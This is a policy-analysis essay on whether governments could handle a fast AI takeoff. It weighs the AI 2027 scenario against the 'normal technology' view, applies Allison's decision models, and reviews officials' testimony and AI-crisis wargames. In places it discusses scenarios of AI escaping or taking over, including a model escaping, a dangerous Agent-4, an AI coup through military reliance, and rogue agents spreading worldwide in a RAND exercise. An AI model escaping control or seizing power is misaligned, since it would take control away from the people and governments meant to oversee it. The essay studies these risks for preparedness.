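Kapoor and Narayanan are much less optimistic about the American government than about AI. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and officials to help hospitals, schools and power companies protect themselves. They think decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have left the government bad at all this. By May 2026 the government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. The President can act alone, which makes unilateral action tempting.

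That sounds a lot like the government in *AI 2027*, where Congress does little and the President occasionally does something drastic. This pattern doesn't depend on how fast AI moves, so a person could accept the normal technology view and still find the scenario's politics believable.

### A takeoff inside one company

The most serious problem for the thesis is that the takeoff in *AI 2027* requires very little diffusion. OpenBrain uses its models to improve its own research, so Agent-4 would still exist by September 2027 even if hospitals, factories and law firms ignored those models completely.

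AI Futures Project makes this argument, saying that only the AI companies, the government and the military have to adopt AI quickly for its scenario to work. The companies are experts at using AI, and few rules stop them. Early in 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cited a report that Claude was writing 70–90% of the code for Anthropic's future models. In a survey that AI Futures Project cites, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year before it hires OpenBrain in the scenario.

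Narayanan and Kapoor have two main answers. First, benefits and risks come from deploying AI, so even very fast progress inside a company need not have fast effects outside it. Second, this progress would run into limits that AI can't remove by improving its own design. Building a truly general AI would require long experience of the real world, where learning is slow and experiments on people and organizations are costly. In the guide, they say this is why they don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if companies achieved such self-improvement.

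The first answer is convincing about jobs and economic growth, but weaker about security. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't need to go through slow organizational adoption. The same could apply to a thief who steals a model, or to a model that escapes. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their view of the economy but not of the risks.

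The second answer is partly a prediction about AI research. AI Futures Project replies that people learn to drive in a few months, so AI may only need to learn more from less data. The history of electricity can't settle this disagreement, because AI might help design better AI, whereas power stations played no such role in their own improvement.

Diffusion matters more later in *AI 2027*, because the robot factories in the race ending could take much longer to build in reality. AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help cut red tape, but Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that AI could produce a truly post-human bureaucracy. A slower industrial expansion would give the government more time to notice that something was wrong. But officials in the scenario rely on the AI for advice by then, so they might not use that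 time.

Another limitation is that Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need separate study. Their thesis mostly does not answer AI Futures Project's argument that military competition will discourage the government from restraining civilian AI companies, because the military depends on them. In *AI 2027*, the President lets OpenBrain continue largely because he fears losing to China.

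Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to focus on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. Rules about use could work well for hospitals and banks but miss a company that, like OpenBrain, uses its best model only for its own research. If a takeoff happened inside such a company, the transparency requirements would be the most important part of the policy.

### What the two sides agree on

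At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Four months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of the coauthors had worked on *AI 2027*.

The agreement depends on defining strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until it reaches that level. Automating one part of research would shift the bottleneck to another, so progress would speed up, but not dramatically. Both sides also agree that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived and companies deployed it within ten years.

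They also shared several expectations about the next few years:

- AI would probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- It might still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year the world would look basically as it did in 2025.
- Until strong AGI, AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods, and in early 2029 it would still not discover new science independently.

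The *AI 2027* team barely accepted the third expectation. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

In the joint statement, both sides also support independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and government experts who can follow what AI companies are doing. They agree that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Most importantly for takeoff scenarios, they agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should look out for one.

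This agreement partly fills the gap in rules about use. A government that followed it would know about Agent-4 much sooner than Congress does in *AI 2027*, whether or not its officials expected a takeoff. But the agreement offers less guidance on deciding to stop a dangerous model, which is harder than knowing about it.

### How the expectations look in late 2026

Some of the shared expectations about capabilities already look wrong. In a May 2026 post, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticized the evidence for Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. For example, Google's "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing code. But Kapoor and colleagues accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work almost independently for very long periods on some kinds of task.

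The expectation about science has fared worse. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. This shows that AI can discover something new well before 2029. It doesn't refute the claim that the outside world slows research down, because mathematics doesn't need laboratories or experiments on people. METR found that research at Anthropic has also sped up, though whether that counts as dramatic is debatable.

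Both camps signed the statement, so these surprises count against both. The surprises suggest that AI can do a lot of research before it matches people at everything, so governments that wait for strong AGI before acting would have less warning.

The economic predictions have done better. Thompson observed in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that looked easy to automate had rising employment and wages. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this, but it doesn't distinguish their view from *AI 2027* very well, since both predicted gradual diffusion before strong AGI.

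It is hard to say what evidence would change their minds. They wrote in the guide that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of the thesis, because the thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan had said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. He was still presenting the view in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

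But Narayanan and Kapoor have given self-improvement more attention in their work. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He urged researchers to take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization that will study the prospects for self-improvement and the pace of diffusion. They still expect human and organizational change to set the speed, but say institutions need serious reform to keep doing their jobs.

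## Institutionalists: a government is not one person deciding

Institutionalists, who explain what governments do by their organizations, rules and interests, would object that takeoff scenarios leave out most of the government. In *AI 2027*, the President, a few advisers and later the Oversight Committee make almost every important American decision. According to a summary on the AI 2027 website, the superintelligence in one version of the future helps the committee's members pursue their own goals. The federal government employs about two million civilians, and most of them appear only as the bureaucracy that slows down a Pentagon contract.

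Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and security at Georgia Tech, comes close to this objection in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He compares predictions of superintelligence, including *AI 2027*, to religious prophecies of the end times. He thinks the real dangers of military AI come from "normal organizations and politics." Leaders may expect too much from automated weapons and stumble into long wars, and officers who let AI write their analyses may forget how to think through a problem. He adds that AI companies and defense contractors profit from talk of a race for superintelligence.

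That last point would hold in a fast takeoff too, since the people warning a President about China might also be competing for the contracts. But most of the essay depends on Lindsay's view of AI. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, partly because he thinks computers can't care about anything. Six months later an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. This makes such extreme confidence harder to defend, though it doesn't show that computers care about anything. Lindsay also gives few examples of how governments make decisions, but the Cuban missile crisis provides some.

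### Allison's three models

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the blockade in more than one way. He thought most analysts treated a country as a single person with a plan. Someone watching a chess game on a screen, without seeing who moves the pieces, will naturally assume each side has one player. But several organizations might be moving the pieces by their own routines, or several players with different aims might be bargaining over every move.

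The usual approach is the unitary actor model, in which a country has goals, compares its options and picks the one that serves those goals best. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's options ranged from doing nothing to invading Cuba. In this model, he chose a blockade because it was firm but left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and gave him a chance to back down.

In the organizational model, a government does what its agencies have practiced. Leaders can choose only among actions that some agency already knows how to take, and the agency then carries them out in its own way. The best prediction of what a government will do tomorrow is therefore what its organizations are doing today. For example, by December 7, 1941, the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and several signs that Japan was about to act, but the Navy at Pearl Harbor did the same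 things that day as it had done the day before.

In the bargaining model, officials with different jobs and beliefs compete to get their way. The result is often a compromise that none of them intended.

The models have been influential but are not well-tested laws. *Rethinking Allison's Models* calls the work a landmark but concludes that all three models need substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviews the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper and contends that it neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original's conceptual problems. The models are probably most useful as a source of questions about a particular decision.

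### The nationalization memo, three ways

In *AI 2027*, a staffer's memo in February 2027 gives the President options ranging from business as usual to nationalizing OpenBrain, and he chooses to add security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract. *AI 2027* describes this decision in a few sentences, so applying Allison's models to it requires some guessing about how the agencies would behave.

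The decision is easy to defend as the choice of a unitary actor. The United States wants to stay ahead of China and keep Agent-2 secure. Nationalization might improve security but slow OpenBrain down. Stricter contract terms have few drawbacks and still allow nationalization later, much as the blockade left Kennedy free to attack Cuba. The unitary-actor model also predicts that the government will reconsider when the facts change. China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards, which strengthens the case for nationalization, but the White House only adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

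The organizational model explains that modest response better. The Pentagon already has a contract with OpenBrain and lawyers who know how to add terms to it, but no agency has ever run a leading AI company. The President therefore picks something an agency could start immediately. The government later uses the same contract to require security clearances in May and to set up the Oversight Committee in October.

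Under this model, if the President had ordered nationalization, the Department of Energy might have tried to run OpenBrain like a nuclear weapons laboratory and the Pentagon might have tried to run it like a weapons program, while OpenBrain's researchers went on training Agent-3 as before. Allison warns that agencies rarely carry out such unfamiliar projects the way their leaders intended.

In the bargaining model, the result depends on who takes part in the decision. Someone suggests nationalization, and other cabinet officials call it premature. The tech executives who advise the President may fear that their own companies would be next. Energy officials might want to control OpenBrain, and the Pentagon might not want to lose its supplier to them. The few people at the AI Safety Institute who know about Agent-2 may understand it best but have the least influence. The government settles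 on new security terms because nobody strongly opposes them, even if nobody thinks they are enough. The President might have read the same memo and taken over the company if his closest advisers had been generals. An official who lost the argument could also reopen it by calling a senator or a reporter.

An analyst who already knows the outcome can make any of the three models fit it, which is one of their weaknesses. The models differ more in what would have changed the President's decision. In the unitary actor model, that would have taken new evidence about the danger. In the other two, the same evidence might have led to a different decision if an agency had a plan ready or the President had different advisers.

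The scene also shows that *AI 2027* doesn't treat the government entirely as one person. It includes disagreement in the cabinet, advisers with their own interests and a slow Pentagon. The institutionalist criticism is stronger against the slowdown ending, in which the President shuts down five rival AI projects within weeks. That would require several agencies to work together quickly on something new, and the scenario hardly mentions them.

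### Slow to start and hard to keep still

A government made up of many organizations is slow to do anything new. On October 4, 1962, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected there were missiles. The flight that found them took place ten days later. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for less risky alternatives, and the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. In August 2027, OpenBrain makes about as much algorithmic progress in ten days as would normally take eight months, and agencies would have much more reason to fight over control of the company than over one flight.

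The same fragmentation makes it hard to keep a government inactive. A President who wanted to leave OpenBrain alone might restrain his own agencies, but he would also have to deal with Congress, the courts and fifty states. When the federal government loosened its AI rules in 2025, California and New York passed their own laws. During Covid, governors closed much of the country. In 2026, two federal courts responded differently to the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. These cases support the passivity objection, because it would be surprising if nobody outside the White House took serious action during a long takeoff.

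But the government may be active without addressing the main danger. In March 1940, General George Marshall asked that Army intelligence set up a branch to evaluate the information it collected. The Army gave intelligence more staff, but mostly put them to work on its existing espionage program. At the end of 1941, Army intelligence was still concerned almost entirely with subversion. Similarly, most of the government's measures in *AI 2027* are about spies and China, and only two are about losing control of AI. Real agencies might well make the same mistake, since they have practiced catching spies for decades and have never had to contain an AI.

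Allison also expects agencies to keep programs going after they stop being worthwhile. An agency that had come to depend on Agent-4 would probably resist shutting it off. An institutionalist can therefore doubt both scenarios in which the government does nothing and scenarios in which it carries out a coherent plan. A faster takeoff would strengthen this criticism, because agencies would have less time to learn anything new.

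### Whether crises put decisions in few hands

Someone defending the scenarios could reply that a few people do take over in an emergency. The missile crisis partly supports this. Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, the ExCom, and told them to set all other work aside. One participant remembered a sense of complete equality, in which rank mattered little because secrecy kept the members' staffs away. They settled on the blockade within a week. Secrecy also keeps the group small in *AI 2027*, where only a few dozen officials know everything Agent-2 can do. Congress can also hand power to the President quickly. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it voted to let him use military force, with one vote against.

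Allison picked the missile crisis because it looked like an ideal case for the unitary actor model, and he still found that organizations shaped the result. A small group, the ExCom, made the choice from options that the Air Force had largely determined. Most of the group at first liked the idea of an air strike on only the missiles. The Air Force prepared a much larger attack of up to 500 sorties, partly because it classified the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts later found that moving and reassembling them took six days. By the end of the second week a limited strike had become a serious option, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

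Kennedy also had trouble controlling how the Navy carried out his decision. He ordered it to move the blockade closer to Cuba so that Khrushchev would have more time to think. Allison concludes from the ships' positions that the Navy did not do this, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Navy's chief what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the admiral waved a manual of regulations in his face.

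A court can also undo what a President decides in a crisis. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A President who took over an AI company against its will could meet the same result. The speed of the ruling also counts against the claim by Kokotajlo and colleagues that courts are too slow to matter, at least early in their story. In 55 days, OpenBrain makes between five and six months' worth of algorithmic progress at its February 2027 speed, and more than seven years' worth at its September speed.

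The evidence suggests that crises concentrate decisions in a small group more than they concentrate the information behind those decisions or the work of carrying them out. The Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4 is therefore fairly believable, but the committee would depend on OpenBrain for most of what it knew, as the ExCom depended on the Air Force. The reply is less convincing about the February memo, because at that point the President has seen an impressive demonstration but most of Washington doesn't know there is an emergency.

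### Whether AI could replace the bureaucracy

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that a powerful enough AI could make governments faster and more consistent by doing the work of their organizations. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they build on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited time and attention manage a complicated world. One way is to build institutions that simplify it. Markets reduce information about supply and demand to a price, bureaucracies sort people into categories, and democracies turn millions of opinions into votes. Farrell and Shalizi see large language models, which condense a vast amount of text, as another way to simplify information.

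Every simplification leaves something out, which usually helps some people and hurts others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Storage elevator owners could then mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to fit existing institutions in some places and conflict with them in others. The branches of the American military use different terms for similar things, and language models could translate between them. But some of the terms differ because the branches work differently, and an easy translation might hide that. In China, national leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, so the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders relied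 on AI reports instead, the officials could try to influence the documents that the AI reads. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese state is much more obedient, and when its leader decides to centralize AI research, it happens.

Their most important argument is that officials often have to choose between goals that no common scale can measure. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to balance military production against the needs of civilians. With better calculations, the board could have predicted how each choice would affect both, but it would still have had to make a political judgment about how much civilian hardship was acceptable. Similarly, the members of the Oversight Committee could get perfect forecasts from an AI and still disagree about what to do.

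This argument would hold even in a fast takeoff, but some of their other arguments depend on the kind of AI. For instance, they expect AI to handle unusual cases badly because statistical models do better in common situations by doing worse in rare ones. They limit their conclusions to AI that descends from current technology, and say they are not trying to predict the future. A superintelligence might not have these weaknesses.

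Farrell and Shalizi also suggest that claims about AGI have already helped to shrink the American state. DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the second Trump administration, removed large parts of the federal bureaucracy. Soon after the 2024 election, one of the two asked someone close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person said it wouldn't, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Farrell and Shalizi also quote Dean Ball, who wrote, before he drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan, that AI agents might let a President exercise executive power far more completely.

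One conversation and a few essays are weak evidence about what caused the cuts, and Farrell and Shalizi accept that many causes overlapped. But if they are even partly right, predicting a takeoff can make a government less able to handle one, because an official who expects AI to run the agencies next year has little reason to keep the people who know how to run them.

### An overpowering state or an overwhelmed one

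Farrell and Shalizi criticize *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) for expecting AI to solve too many of bureaucracy's problems. The paper, whose coauthor Séb Krier later criticized Plan A, says AI may soon match or beat people at every kind of decision. It agrees that governments are not monolithic. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only while the state and society keep each other's power in balance. The paper warns that AI could upset this balance by making either one too powerful.

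On one side, the state becomes too powerful. AI could watch every security camera and check every record, so the government could enforce even laws that officials now apply with discretion. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled self-driving software that rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do when a junction is empty. Police officers can overlook this, but the software made every instance visible to regulators. A government that applied the same scrutiny to people could punish every minor offense and use the same tools against its critics.

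On the other side, the state becomes overwhelmed. If people and companies adopt AI faster than agencies do, they could create false identities or hide their money in structures that no official understands. Criminals could use AI to interfere with elections or organize an insurgency. Bullock and colleagues also cite a study of a tax department that used AI to find fake companies. The AI gave the department better information, and inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for what to do next.

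Bullock and colleagues also give a reason why the governments in takeoff scenarios, run by only a few people, could become realistic. A President's order now passes through many people who can question it, delay it or refuse to carry it out. A future agency might be a single AI system running as many copies of itself as it needs. Bullock and colleagues expect a very small number of people to make the decisions unless the system's designers deliberately spread control. A President and a committee could then run much of the government without anyone else's cooperation.

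Farrell and Shalizi predict the opposite, that AI will leave bureaucracies harder to control than its critics or supporters expect. Nobody knows exactly what a language model leaves out when it summarizes a report, so officials would have trouble correcting for the omissions. The tax department's experience fits their view, but it involved a much weaker AI than the one Bullock and colleagues have in mind.

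In *AI 2027*, the government makes many of its most important decisions before AI could have rebuilt its agencies. Allison's evidence is therefore more relevant to 2027, while the fears of Bullock and colleagues are more relevant to the years after. Bullock and colleagues want governments to use scenarios to test their institutions in advance, which could help in both periods. If an agency had already rehearsed taking control of a large data center, the President would have a more realistic alternative to another contract amendment when he opened the memo in February.

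## What former officials say, and what players do in exercises

No government has been through a takeoff, so the evidence on how one would behave is indirect. Two people who made AI policy in the White House have described how that process worked, and several groups have run exercises in which players, some of them real officials, handle an imaginary AI crisis.

### Dean Ball and reactive government

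Dean Ball worked in the White House for five months in 2025 and was the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's program for AI. That September, after he had left, he told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive" because it responds to the public's impulses. He acknowledged that people get angry when a government reacts to events instead of anticipating them.

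This is mostly a view about how governments should behave. Ball worries that early rules would lock the country into solving the wrong problem, since nobody knows yet what form advanced AI will take or how companies will make money from it. He makes exceptions for well-defined dangers and for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements. He has followed his own advice, opposing a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supporting the state's SB 53 a year later, after new models that could reason impressed him.

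Waiting for the public makes sense if the public can see the problem in time. In *AI 2027*, people learn about Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo. Ball may be less troubled by this because he expects slower change, so his case for waiting depends partly on how fast AI moves. He thinks superintelligence could arrive in five to ten years, but he doubts that AI could take over overnight, since connecting it to the physical world and replacing old equipment will take a long time.

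Ball's account of what slows agencies down is better evidence, because he saw it firsthand. Under freedom of information law, an official's questions to a chatbot may count as records that anyone can request. Privacy rules and procurement cause more delay. Agencies that have cut staff may have unspent salary money, but they can't move it to the IT budget, which pays for AI. Young staffers get around these obstacles by using AI on their personal accounts. While drafting the Action Plan, Ball asked AI models to list every legal power available to him on a given issue. So a President's aides could be getting good advice from AI long before the agencies that carry out his decisions can use it.

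Ball saw the same slowness in the military. Wiblin asked whether competition might push a country into letting AI make most of its military decisions, which could allow the AI to stage a coup. Ball replied that in government he had seen the opposite problem, which was getting the military to use current AI at all. He expects linking all its equipment together to take 15 to 20 years, maybe more. Some of its nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. He also complained that AI forecasts tend to go to "asymptotic extremes," in which AI completely controls everything, though he was talking about forecasting in general, not *AI 2027*.

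His testimony counts against any story in which the armed forces hand control to AI within a year or two. It counts less against the 2027 events in *AI 2027*, where the Pentagon is already slow to adopt OpenBrain's models and the danger develops inside the company.

Ball also predicts that the government will overregulate AI, because therapists, screenwriters, teachers' unions and others will use the law to protect their jobs. If he is right, Congress and the states could regulate AI heavily and still do little about the most dangerous systems.

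He now has a stake in the matter. Hidden Forces' *AI Governance and the National Security State* introduces him as the incoming head of strategic futures at OpenAI. But his doubts about regulation predate that job, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the trouble with IT budgets.

### Ben Buchanan and the chip controls

Ben Buchanan worked in the Biden White House from 2021 to January 2025, serving as special adviser on AI in his final years there. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he describes what he and his colleagues expected and what they did about it.

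He arrived believing, though he couldn't yet prove it, that AI would be important for national security and that progress would depend on computing power. A small group of officials who shared these beliefs wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Most of the White House was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, heard them out. The government imposed the controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

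The chip controls are a good counterexample to the idea that governments only react, and people who find scenario governments too passive can fairly cite them. Officials acted on a forecast when few voters cared about AI, and they kept the policy even though the chip company Nvidia was unhappy about it. But the controls were aimed at China, and the US government in *AI 2027* also acts quickly against China. Buchanan adds that officials didn't need to believe in AGI to support the controls. They justified them by citing other uses of the chips, such as modeling nuclear weapons.

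The controls also took a long time. Buchanan had published the main argument in 2020, and he then spent most of two years in the White House before the government acted on it. He had imagined that "someone — maybe the president — just makes a decision and then it all happens." Instead, he had to persuade one agency after another. When he made a point in one meeting, somebody replied that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory, but they were doing the practice. He came to think that some of this process is useful, because a government shouldn't lightly cut off a huge country from an important technology. Allison's bargaining model describes his experience much better than a model in which the President decides alone.

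The policy had gaps even then. Buchanan would now choose different technical limits for the chips and would act sooner on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him, pointed out that exports of chip-making equipment had doubled after the controls began. The office that enforces the controls is chronically short of money. Buchanan disputes that the government is incapable of enforcing such rules, and says the administration hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up its AI abilities.

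A government can also lose those abilities quickly. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, and Buchanan's team was gone by January. Buchanan fears that the intelligence agencies have since lost many of the people who understood the technology best, including the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. A government's ability to handle a takeoff might therefore depend a great deal on the year it began.

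Buchanan and Ball disagree about acting on a forecast. Ball wants to see what the technology looks like before taking big steps, while Buchanan mainly regrets not doing more, and sooner. They disagree less than this suggests, because Ball was talking about rules for American companies and Buchanan about chips for China. Buchanan praises Ball's Action Plan for proposing tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and complains only that the administration hasn't put them in place.

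They agree that the US military is adopting AI too slowly. Buchanan compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War and Germany put to better use at the start of the Second. He disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies, which would benefit if the government bought more AI, as he recommends.

### JD Vance on pausing

Ball and Buchanan were describing government in general, but Vice President JD Vance, who is still in office, has commented on a question that *AI 2027* raises directly. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

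The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces the same worry when it votes on Agent-4. Vance's answer makes it more plausible that a well-informed leader would let a dangerous project continue. But he didn't dismiss a pause, and a politician who has never had to make this choice may not know what he would do. His answer also isn't independent of the scenario, because he had just read its account of an American government that is afraid to stop because of China and may partly have been repeating it.

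Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, criticized a named scenario, Plan A, while the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz was talking about the real government. These are only a handful of people, all interested enough in AI to discuss it in public. A Treasury secretary who had hardly thought about AI before the crisis might behave quite differently.

### How the exercises work

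Testimony about ordinary policymaking may be a poor guide to an emergency. Exercises are supposed to help with this, but Schneider recalled Sullivan saying that there is no way to simulate living through a crisis. Girven, who works on exercises at the think tank RAND, writes that their goal is "not prediction but preparedness."

AI Futures Project ran its own exercises before it published *AI 2027*. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they designed. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations, and RAND has published reports on several of its scenarios, including three titled *Infinite Potential*: Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) on Two Moonshots; Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) on Robot Insurgency; and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues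 (2026) on Viral Uplift.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Opening situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 exercise | More than 30 | 8–14 per game | A US company has a superhuman coder, and China has stolen it |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8–12 per game | The present day |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 per game | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all | A cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles |
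| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | An AI-generated virus has escaped and is causing a pandemic |

These groups are not entirely separate. Matt Chessen, who worked on two of the RAND reports, also gave feedback on drafts of *AI 2027*.

### The exercises behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* cites about 25 exercises. AI Futures Project elsewhere says more than a dozen informed the scenario and that it has now run more than 30. Each lasts four hours. The players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as journalists and congressional staffers.

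The exercise begins in April 2027, partly because AI Futures Project thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, so it can't test that belief. It also starts two months after the President in *AI 2027* decides not to nationalize OpenBrain, one of the decisions Max Harms found hard to believe.

From April onwards, AI Futures Project expects governments to consider extreme moves, and the games end in very different ways. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war. AI Futures Project doesn't report how often each of these happens, so the exercises show that intelligent people can play a passive government without finding it absurd, but not that a real one would probably be passive. The same people designed the exercise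 and wrote the scenario, so any agreement between the two may only reflect what they already believed.

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each team chooses its policies and research without knowing what the others will do that turn, and can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The companies work their way up to "radically transformative AI," and another dice roll determines whether it is safe. A game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that his group had spent a lot of time on a shorter version, but "it just doesn't work."

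Government teams were usually slow. Even when companies were automating jobs on a huge scale or closing in on the most advanced AI, some government players were still busy with misinformation and data protection. The American team spent much of its time on elections. When teams did plan ahead, they often didn't plan far enough. Global stability, which the game scores out of 10, starts at 7 and tended to fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

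Much of this comes from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate them or prepare in advance. Each turn represents two years, and the first tabletop version gave each team only two policy actions per turn. The Trump administration took two policy actions on AI in its first week, when it revoked Biden's AI order and issued its own.

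The rules also make nationalization harder for the United States than for China. An American team that tries to take over a company may have to pass extra tests, which represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. American teams mostly settled for partnerships with companies late in the game and very rarely used the Defense Production Act. An institutionalist would probably approve of these rules, but the facilitators wrote the obstacles into the game, so the teams' choices are not evidence that real Presidents would face them.

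The choices that the rules left to players are more informative. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay deploying it. No team delayed because of an imminent safety problem, though many of the players knew about the dangers and some worked on them professionally. In the few games with a deal to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. This is discouraging for Plan A, although Plan A is meant to remove the incentive to cheat, and cheating in the games was harder when teams had put more effort into verification.

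Even so, it is much easier to gamble with humanity in a game. A player who deploys unsafe AI faces no consequences outside the game, and a player who waits may lose to another team. Real executives and officials would have to consider the danger to their own families.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that governments that took strong action on safety early in a game sometimes lost interest later, so they warned that the attention governments were paying to AI risk in 2024 might not last. The warning gained support when Trump revoked Biden's order six months after the last of the 43 games. The designers wanted governments to stay engaged, so the games would not have led to this warning if they had merely reflected the designers' hopes.

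The study is still a collection of impressions. It relies on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and coauthored the study, and who had filled out a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. AI companies, think tanks and university courses arranged games, but governments are not among the main types of client listed. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. They tended to play China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety, which may reflect Westerners' ideas about China more than how its government would act.

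### RAND's crises

RAND's exercises probably come closest to a real meeting, because more of their players have attended one. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, including everyone in the fourth run. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security, and had two hours to recommend a response. In the first half, they learned of a huge cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure but didn't know who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

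The players knew there was an emergency and were willing to act. They wanted to isolate data centers that might be infected and take vulnerable machines offline. Once they knew about the rogue AI, they went as far as suggesting electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, to fight it. But they thought the government had little ability to carry out a targeted shutdown and would need the cooperation of many private companies, some of them foreign. They also noted that the United States had no plan for this.

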